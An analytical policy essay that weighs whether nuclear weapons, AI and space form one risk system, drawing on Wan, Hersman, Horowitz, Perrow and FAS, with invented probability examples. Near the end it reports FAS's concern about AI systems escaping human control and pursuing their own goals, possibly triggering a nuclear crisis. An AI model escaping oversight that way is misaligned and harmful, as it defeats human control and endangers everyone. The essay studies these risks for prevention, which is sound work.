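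Governments can take some measures without an international agreement, such as a fail-safe review, in which independent experts search a country's own nuclear systems for ways that an accident, a cyberattack or a false warning could lead to nuclear use. The United States held one at the end of the Cold War, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Reviewers with the right clearances could check whether satellite and radar alarms pass through the same program, or whether a language model's summary could reach the president without a label. They could also ask for changes long before governments agreed on what "human control" means. But other countries would have to take the results on trust, and a review of one country's systems would not show how an opponent might misread them.

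Incident agreements deal with that second problem. A 1971 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately if they detect signs of interference with their missile warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar arrangement with China could cover unexplained satellite failures and dangerous behaviour by automated systems. Officials could ask about an incident instead of guessing, without having to agree on what counts as AI. This would work only if the other side responded and was believed, which would be hardest after an actual attack.

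Limits on cyber operations would go further by forbidding some of the interference. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that could exploit such a weakness launched a nuclear attack. These were also simulations, but people played them, so they are useful evidence that the temptation is not confined to language models.

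Besides the problem of definition that Acton raises, a ban would be hard to enforce because spying on a network requires much the same access as disabling it. A government could still order its agencies to stay out of the parts of an opponent's network that carry launch orders and missile warnings, and require the head of government to approve any exception. The opponent could not verify the order, but it would be less likely to find an intruder there during a crisis and conclude that an attack had begun.

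## Whether the three should be analysed as one system

Negotiators may have good reasons to keep nuclear weapons, space and AI on separate agendas even if the dangers interact. Analysts, however, can safely study the three separately only if trouble in one does not make trouble in the others much more likely.

### The case for joint analysis

Wan, who directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, makes the most direct case for analysing the three together. More states, including ones without nuclear weapons, can now damage nuclear forces with drones, cyber operations or precise conventional missiles. Meanwhile, nuclear-armed states are widening the circumstances in which they might use nuclear weapons. Besides Russia's 2024 doctrine, Wan cites a 2022 North Korean law that allows pre-emptive attack, including on a non-nuclear state acting "in collusion" with a nuclear one. Vague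 policies add to the problem. The United States says its nuclear forces deter "all forms of strategic attack", a phrase that covers more as new forms of attack emerge.

Governments also have little shared experience of conflict in space or cyberspace. One government might move a satellite close to another country's dual-use satellite and think it routine, while the other sees preparation for war. Ministries within the same government may also disagree about what the move means. Small cyber intrusions that a government tolerates one at a time could add up to something it treats as an attack.

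Wan thinks the debate concentrates too much on AI inside NC3, which he calls "often the focal point of technological discussions". He asks governments to consider the wider setting in which leaders make nuclear decisions. His criticism is fair, because interceptors in orbit and software that searches for mobile missiles could both affect a nuclear decision without being part of NC3.

Wan's example is the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. After a terrorist attack near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck what it said were terrorist bases in Pakistan. Mainstream news outlets in both countries then broadcast AI-generated material that falsely showed captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets. India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, said the armed forces spent 15 percent of their time countering false reports. Wan thinks such material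 "could easily have spiralled" the crisis into a longer war and possibly a nuclear confrontation.

The episode supports Wan's point about NC3, because the falsehoods spread through television, not a warning system. It is weaker evidence of nuclear danger, since Wan does not report that either government changed its nuclear plans because of a fake. His account also does not involve satellites.

#### Wormholes in the escalation ladder

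Hersman's *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) gives a broader theory of how such a crisis could turn nuclear. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war, with a chance for leaders to stop at each rung. Hersman argues that today "holes may suddenly open in the fabric of deterrence", through which a crisis could jump from propaganda and sabotage to the nuclear level.

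Wormholes would matter even if they were rare. If a crisis is ten rungs below nuclear use and has an even chance of climbing each one, it reaches nuclear use about once in 1,000 times. If a wormhole leaves only three rungs, the chance is one in eight. Wormholes that opened in one crisis in 100 would slightly more than double the total risk.

Hersman describes three routes: disinformation and other pressure short of war, the mixing of conventional and nuclear systems, and crises among regional nuclear powers. Disinformation might convince leaders long enough for them to act on it, or they might know it was false and still give in to a public that believed it. After American military vehicles collided on a road during a NATO exercise in Lithuania, a fabricated image suggested that they had killed a local child. Lithuania's defence minister called it a deliberate attempt to turn people against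 their allies. A similar forgery about nuclear forces would be harder to rebut, because secrecy leaves the public knowing so little about how the command system works.

#### Combinations and pairs

In *Introduction*, which opens a set of essays on new technology and strategic stability, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe a combination closer to the three-part claim. AI-enabled surveillance could find mobile missiles and submarines, and swarms of stealthy drones and very fast conventional missiles could attack them. The attacker might then expect the victim to hesitate to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack, even if the attack had destroyed much of its nuclear force. No single technology would create this temptation to attack, because the attacker needs both surveillance to find the targets and weapons to destroy them.

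Two other works that people cite for convergence each deal mostly with two of the three fields. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, examines AI and nuclear weapons in the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. For each use of AI, it considers what role people play, whether the system is a single point of failure, and whether AI helps attack or defence more. Its summary brings in space by recommending investment in AI that makes satellites and networks more resilient, so that enemies have less reason to attack them.

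*Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), grew out of workshops on AI's connections with biology, cyber operations, nuclear risk and military forces, but not with space. FAS calculates risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence and warns that AI may raise all three at once. If AI raised each by half, the calculated risk would more than triple. FAS also describes how failures spread between systems. For example, a cyberattack on a power grid could cut electricity to the computers that analyse surveillance data, leaving commanders with less information in a crisis.

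| Work | What it connects | Does it treat nuclear weapons, AI and space together? |
|---|---|---|
| Wan | AI, cyber, space, advanced conventional and nuclear weapons | Yes, as three of five |
| Hersman | Disinformation, cyber, AI, space, conventional and nuclear weapons | All three appear, among many other tools |
| Trinkunas and Lin | AI, cyber, space, advanced conventional and nuclear weapons | Yes, in some scenarios |
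| CNAS | AI and nuclear weapons | No, mainly a pair |
| FAS | AI with each of several fields | No, mainly pairs that include AI |

The works that cover all three also cover cyber operations and conventional weapons. None gives a reason to limit the system to nuclear weapons, AI and space.

### What coupling means

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the word "coupling" its usual meaning in the study of accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he called a system tightly coupled when its steps follow quickly in a fixed order and operators have little slack and few substitutes if a part fails. He distinguished this from complexity, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but so loosely coupled that a mistake in one department rarely ruins another. Perrow argued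 that systems with both properties will sooner or later have serious accidents, however careful their operators are.

Scott Sagan tested this theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The rival theory was that good training, backups and a strong safety culture can make dangerous technology reliable. Sagan found more near-accidents than that rival theory would predict.

Trinkunas and Lin retell a false alarm from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A bear got into a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and set off an intruder alarm that spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling the start of a war. An officer recognised the mistake before fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off. Even without satellites or AI, the alarm system was tightly coupled, because the alarm spread quickly from base to base, and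 complex in Perrow's sense, because the wrong signal at Volk was an unplanned interaction. There was enough slack to stop the fighters because they were still on the ground.

Coupling, in Perrow's sense, can be tight at one point in a chain and loose at another. It is very tight between a missile alarm and a president's decision, because the steps come in a fixed order and the president has minutes to decide. It is looser between the loss of a warning satellite and a decision to use nuclear weapons, because ground radars can partly substitute for the satellite and leaders may have days to respond.

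Horowitz asks whether AI would make nuclear systems more complex and more tightly coupled. He thinks the answer depends partly on how one explains why there has been no accidental nuclear war so far. People who credit luck will see any added complexity as dangerous, while those who credit planning and training will think militaries can learn to manage AI too.

### The claim in numbers

In a conventional war, an enemy might disable a warning satellite, officers might then accept a false alarm from their software, and leaders might then order a nuclear strike. If each of these three steps had a 0.1 chance (an invented figure, and far too high for the last step) and the steps were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

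Now suppose that losing the satellite raises the chance of each later step to 0.5, because the software has less data and the leaders are frightened. The chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is 25 times as high. In general it is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

where A, B and C are the three steps. People who disagree about convergence can agree completely on how often satellites fail or how often software makes mistakes. They disagree about the second and third factors, the conditional chances.

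| What happens after the satellite is lost | Chance of accepting a false alarm | Chance of a nuclear order | Chance of all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| The software makes more mistakes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| The software makes more mistakes and leaders are readier to fire | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Officers distrust the software and leaders wait | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00025 |

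The last row matters because coupling can also reduce danger. Officers who know that a satellite is missing may check every alarm more carefully. Showing that two systems are connected therefore does not establish that the connection makes nuclear war more likely.

### Politics and technology

Sceptics object that leaders' aims matter more than their technology. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability* (Roberts 2021), a review of the research, quotes an earlier article in which Horowitz says that countries "go to war for political reasons" and that accidental wars have been "more myth than reality". Matthew Kroenig also rejects the entanglement argument and doubts that new technology will affect the risk of nuclear war more than politics does.

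The war in Ukraine supports them. The reported danger of nuclear use was greatest when Russia faced defeat on the battlefield, not after an attack on a radar or a bomber. Trinkunas and Lin note that cyberattacks, satellite intelligence and hypersonic missiles have not led to nuclear escalation there so far. They suggest that such tools may let governments achieve large military effects without using nuclear weapons.

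Supporters of joint analysis can accept most of this. Politics may decide whether a crisis happens, but technology affects how likely it is to turn nuclear. Suppose hostile politics raises the chance of a major war in a given year from 1 percent to 10 percent, and new technology raises the chance that such a war turns nuclear from 1 percent to 2 percent. Politics then multiplies the risk of nuclear war by ten, and technology doubles it. Politics matters much more in this example, but a doubled risk is still a good reason to study the technology.

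This reply justifies studying technology, but it does not by itself justify studying the three technologies as a system, because the doubling might come entirely from one of them.

### Confidence in retaliation

In a theory that competes with convergence, Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A confident government doesn't need to automate its warning or launch systems and can keep slower methods it understands. An insecure one may accept unreliable software because it fears losing its weapons or leaders before anyone can act. The same program might therefore be harmless in one country and dangerous in another.

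Horowitz also thinks the speed of technical progress matters. He expects the most danger if AI improves at a moderate pace, when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy programs that still have serious faults. Very fast progress would give militaries reliable programs sooner, while very slow progress would leave them without enough trust in AI to deploy it.

The two theories can lead to different predictions. If the number and strength of technical links determined the danger, the United States should cause the most concern, because it depends heavily on satellites and is putting AI into many military systems. Horowitz would worry more about North Korea or Pakistan, which have fewer satellites and weaker AI but less secure nuclear forces. The limited evidence fits his theory somewhat better. Senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI at the core of the nuclear system, while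 Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. But Russia has a large and varied arsenal that could survive an attack, so its interest is not a clear case of insecurity. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's weakness in conventional forces.

The best reply is that confidence in retaliation depends on AI and space. A government might lose confidence because satellites and image-recognition software can find its mobile missiles, or because interceptors in orbit could stop the missiles that survive a first strike. It might then automate its warning system, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. Horowitz's theory explains how the technologies would interact in that sequence. An analyst who studied only AI inside NC3 would miss the cause of the decision to automate.

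This reply works best for China, North Korea and other countries that rely on mobile missiles. It works less well for Britain and France, because satellites and orbital interceptors can't readily find their submarines in the open ocean. Interceptors might threaten their missiles after launch, but no likely opponent of either country is building such interceptors.

### Adaptation

Any estimate of danger that assumes only one side improves its technology will be too high. Trinkunas and Lin expect defenders to use new technology as well. In 2019, protesters in Hong Kong dazzled surveillance cameras with handheld lasers and used masks and umbrellas to defeat facial recognition. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that a country could hide mobile missiles from satellites in similar ways, or corrupt the data an enemy uses to train its software. The country would not have to fool the enemy every time, because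 enough doubt about whether a first strike would succeed could prevent one. Large numbers of small satellites could also make an attack in space less useful.

Hiding a missile launcher from radar is much harder than hiding a face from a camera, so the protest is only a loose analogy. Studies of satellite tracking support the same conclusion more directly, because decoys, tunnels and jamming cost much less than the satellites they defeat.

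But adaptation can make things worse, as when a government that fears for its missiles adopts launch on warning. A measure that solves one problem can also create another elsewhere. Russia protected its bombers from Ukrainian drones by gathering almost all of them at one distant base, where a single nuclear warhead could destroy most of the fleet. The United States can protect its satellites against missiles by spreading their work across hundreds of satellites in low orbit, but a nuclear explosion there would threaten them all. Specialists who looked only at drones or only at anti-satellite missiles would count these changes as improvements. These examples are a better argument for joint analysis than any scenario in which everything fails at once, because governments have already made these trade-offs.

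### Two links or three

Many of the examples analysts give of convergence involve only two of the three subjects, nuclear weapons, AI and space. Among Wan's examples, the Viasat cyberattack had no known nuclear role, and satellites made little known difference to Operation Spider Web or to the false reports in India and Pakistan. A reader who sees these examples together may conclude that the three subjects form one system, though no single example involved all three in a way that mattered.

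Three separate pairs could still form a system if trouble travelled from one pair to the next. Analysts who study one technology at a time would have difficulty noticing this. Suppose they estimate the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use under different conditions, as in this invented example:

| Condition | Chance of nuclear use if the effects simply add | Chance of nuclear use if they reinforce each other |
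|---|---|---|
| No satellites lost, no software error | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Satellites lost | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Software error | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Both | 2.1% | 10% |

The first three rows are the same in both columns. A satellite specialist and a software specialist could each do excellent work, add their results and predict 2.1 percent, when the true figure might be 10 percent. Finding the figure in the last row requires studying both problems together.

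The importance of the last row also depends on how often both failures happen in the same crisis. If satellites are lost in one crisis in ten, and software errors independently occur in one in ten, both happen in only one crisis in 100. The average chance of nuclear use is then 0.30 percent if the effects add and 0.38 percent if they reinforce each other, a modest difference. But if losing satellites raises the chance of a software error to one in two, the average with reinforcing effects rises to about 0.74 percent. The strong claim therefore needs evidence that the failures tend to occur together and that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

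Reviewing work available at the end of 2020, Roberts found that most studies examined a single technology and few explored how several interact. This supports Wan's complaint that governments have not thought enough about combinations. People who confidently describe the three as one system also had few studies of combinations to rely on, at least at that time.

### Evidence that could count against it

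A theory that predicts danger from complexity can be hard to refute. If a crisis turns nuclear, the theory looks right, and if it ends peacefully, supporters can say that everyone was lucky. Wan describes the possible routes to nuclear use as "complex, unpredictable and numerous", but does not say what evidence would convince him that the links were weak. He criticises governments for calling these risks unpredictable, because the word lets them avoid responsibility, but using it can also make an analyst's claims hard to disprove.

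Roberts found the same problem in the wider literature, where many studies call new technologies destabilising without explaining how, and assume they are "disruptive" instead of showing it. He also lists opposite conclusions about whether war across several domains would encourage a first strike. It might, because better sensors make a strike more likely to succeed. But better protection could discourage a strike by making it less likely to succeed, and so could the prospect that neither side would escape retaliation in space and cyberspace. All three effects are plausible, so knowing only that technologies interact is not enough for a government to predict which to expect.

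Supporters can respond by making their claim specific enough to test. Wan proposes that governments map particular scenarios and compare their views of which actions are most likely to cause escalation. If governments also recorded who would act in each scenario, on what information and how quickly, exercises could show whether one failure changes what people do next. FAS recommends war games for this purpose because many of the risks arise from how people react to one another under pressure.

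A proper test would use four versions of the same game: one with no failures, one with satellites lost, one with wrong advice from software, and one with both failures. Suppose teams chose nuclear use in 5 percent of games with no failures and 10 percent with either failure alone. If the effects added, the figure with both would be 15 percent. If it were actually 30 percent, researchers would need about 150 games of each version, or 600 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is a great many games for teams of officers. Language models could play them easily, but the results would then apply mainly to language models.

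### One label and many remedies

Diagnosing the problem broadly as convergence can lead to vague advice, such as calls for more dialogue, coordination and awareness, and much of what Wan recommends is of this kind. A narrower diagnosis can lead to a specific change that someone can make. For example, if one program processes both satellite and radar data, engineers can give officers separate access to the raw feeds.

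Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, uses a more selective method. He assesses anti-satellite weapons, AI, constant surveillance from above and hypersonic weapons by how fast each is advancing and spreading, how it affects deterrence and defence, and whether it could directly affect decisions in a crisis. This makes it easier to see which technology causes which problem. The method could miss a danger that appears only when two technologies fail together, though an analyst could add a question about that.

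Wan's list includes some practical steps. Norway and Russia updated their agreement on incidents at sea in 2021 to cover remotely operated deep-sea vehicles, and Wan suggests revising other such agreements for new technology. He also points to early talks between Russia and the United States in 2021 on putting NC3 off limits to cyber operations. Neither step requires accepting that nuclear weapons, AI and space are one system.

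Perrow's theory suggests a more distinctive remedy, loosening the coupling. Trinkunas and Lin propose that the United States could give up its land-based missiles and rely on submarines and bombers. A president would then not need to launch before enemy warheads arrived, and could wait for explosions to confirm the attack. In the three-step example, this might cut the chance of a nuclear order from 0.5 to 0.1, and the chance of the whole chain from 0.025 to 0.005. It would help whether the false alarm came from a damaged satellite, a language model or a faulty chip, so governments would not first have to settle which links are strongest. However, the country would depend more on its submarines, so a breakthrough in finding them would be more serious.

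Trinkunas and Lin also favour older, hardwired warning systems that are operated by people and kept separate from other networks. They say these systems worked well throughout the Cold War, but that overstates their record, given the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Separation would stop some errors from spreading, but it would also keep out useful information, such as evidence from a conventional sensor that an alarm was false.

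### Where the two sides agree

Both sides mostly think AI could make a crisis worse but is unlikely to cause a nuclear war by itself. In SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, which announced a 2020 report, the researcher Lora Saalman called AI technologies "enablers" and said they were unlikely to be the trigger for nuclear use. She pointed to regional rivalries, political tension and misread signals as other factors. Her colleague Petr Topychkanov warned against both overestimating the danger from AI and underestimating the risk of doing nothing.

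These are the views of individual researchers, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2020. But FAS judged similarly in May 2026 that AI was not currently creating entirely new kinds of harm. It made an exception for a future in which AI systems escaped human control and pursued their own goals. Such a system could start a crisis, and deterrence might not work on it, because threats and promises require an opponent that others can identify and bargain with.

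Horowitz acknowledges that neither side has much evidence about AI in nuclear systems. He also accepts one of the convergence camp's main points, that shared nuclear and conventional command systems could put nuclear forces at risk in a purely conventional war. Wan suggests that governments begin with inadvertent escalation, a much narrower subject than the interaction of every new military technology.
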